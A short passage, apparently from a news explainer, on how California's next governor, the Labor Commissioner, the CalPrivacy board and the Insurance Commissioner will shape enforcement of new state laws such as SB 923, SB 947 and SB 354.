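Newsom's successor takes office on January 4, 2027, three days after most of the laws take effect. The new governor cannot repeal them or suspend their enforcement. Proposition 24 also limits the legislature's ability to weaken SB 923 by amendment.

The governor can influence enforcement through the budget and appointments. The governor appoints the Labor Commissioner, whose office will handle most complaints about SB 947, and two of the five members of CalPrivacy's board, including the chair. The Attorney General and two legislative bodies choose the other three, so a new governor alone cannot quickly redirect the agency.

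Voters elect the Attorney General and the Insurance Commissioner separately. Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara, who sponsored SB 354, leaves office in January because of term limits. His successor will have 18 months to prepare to enforce it.
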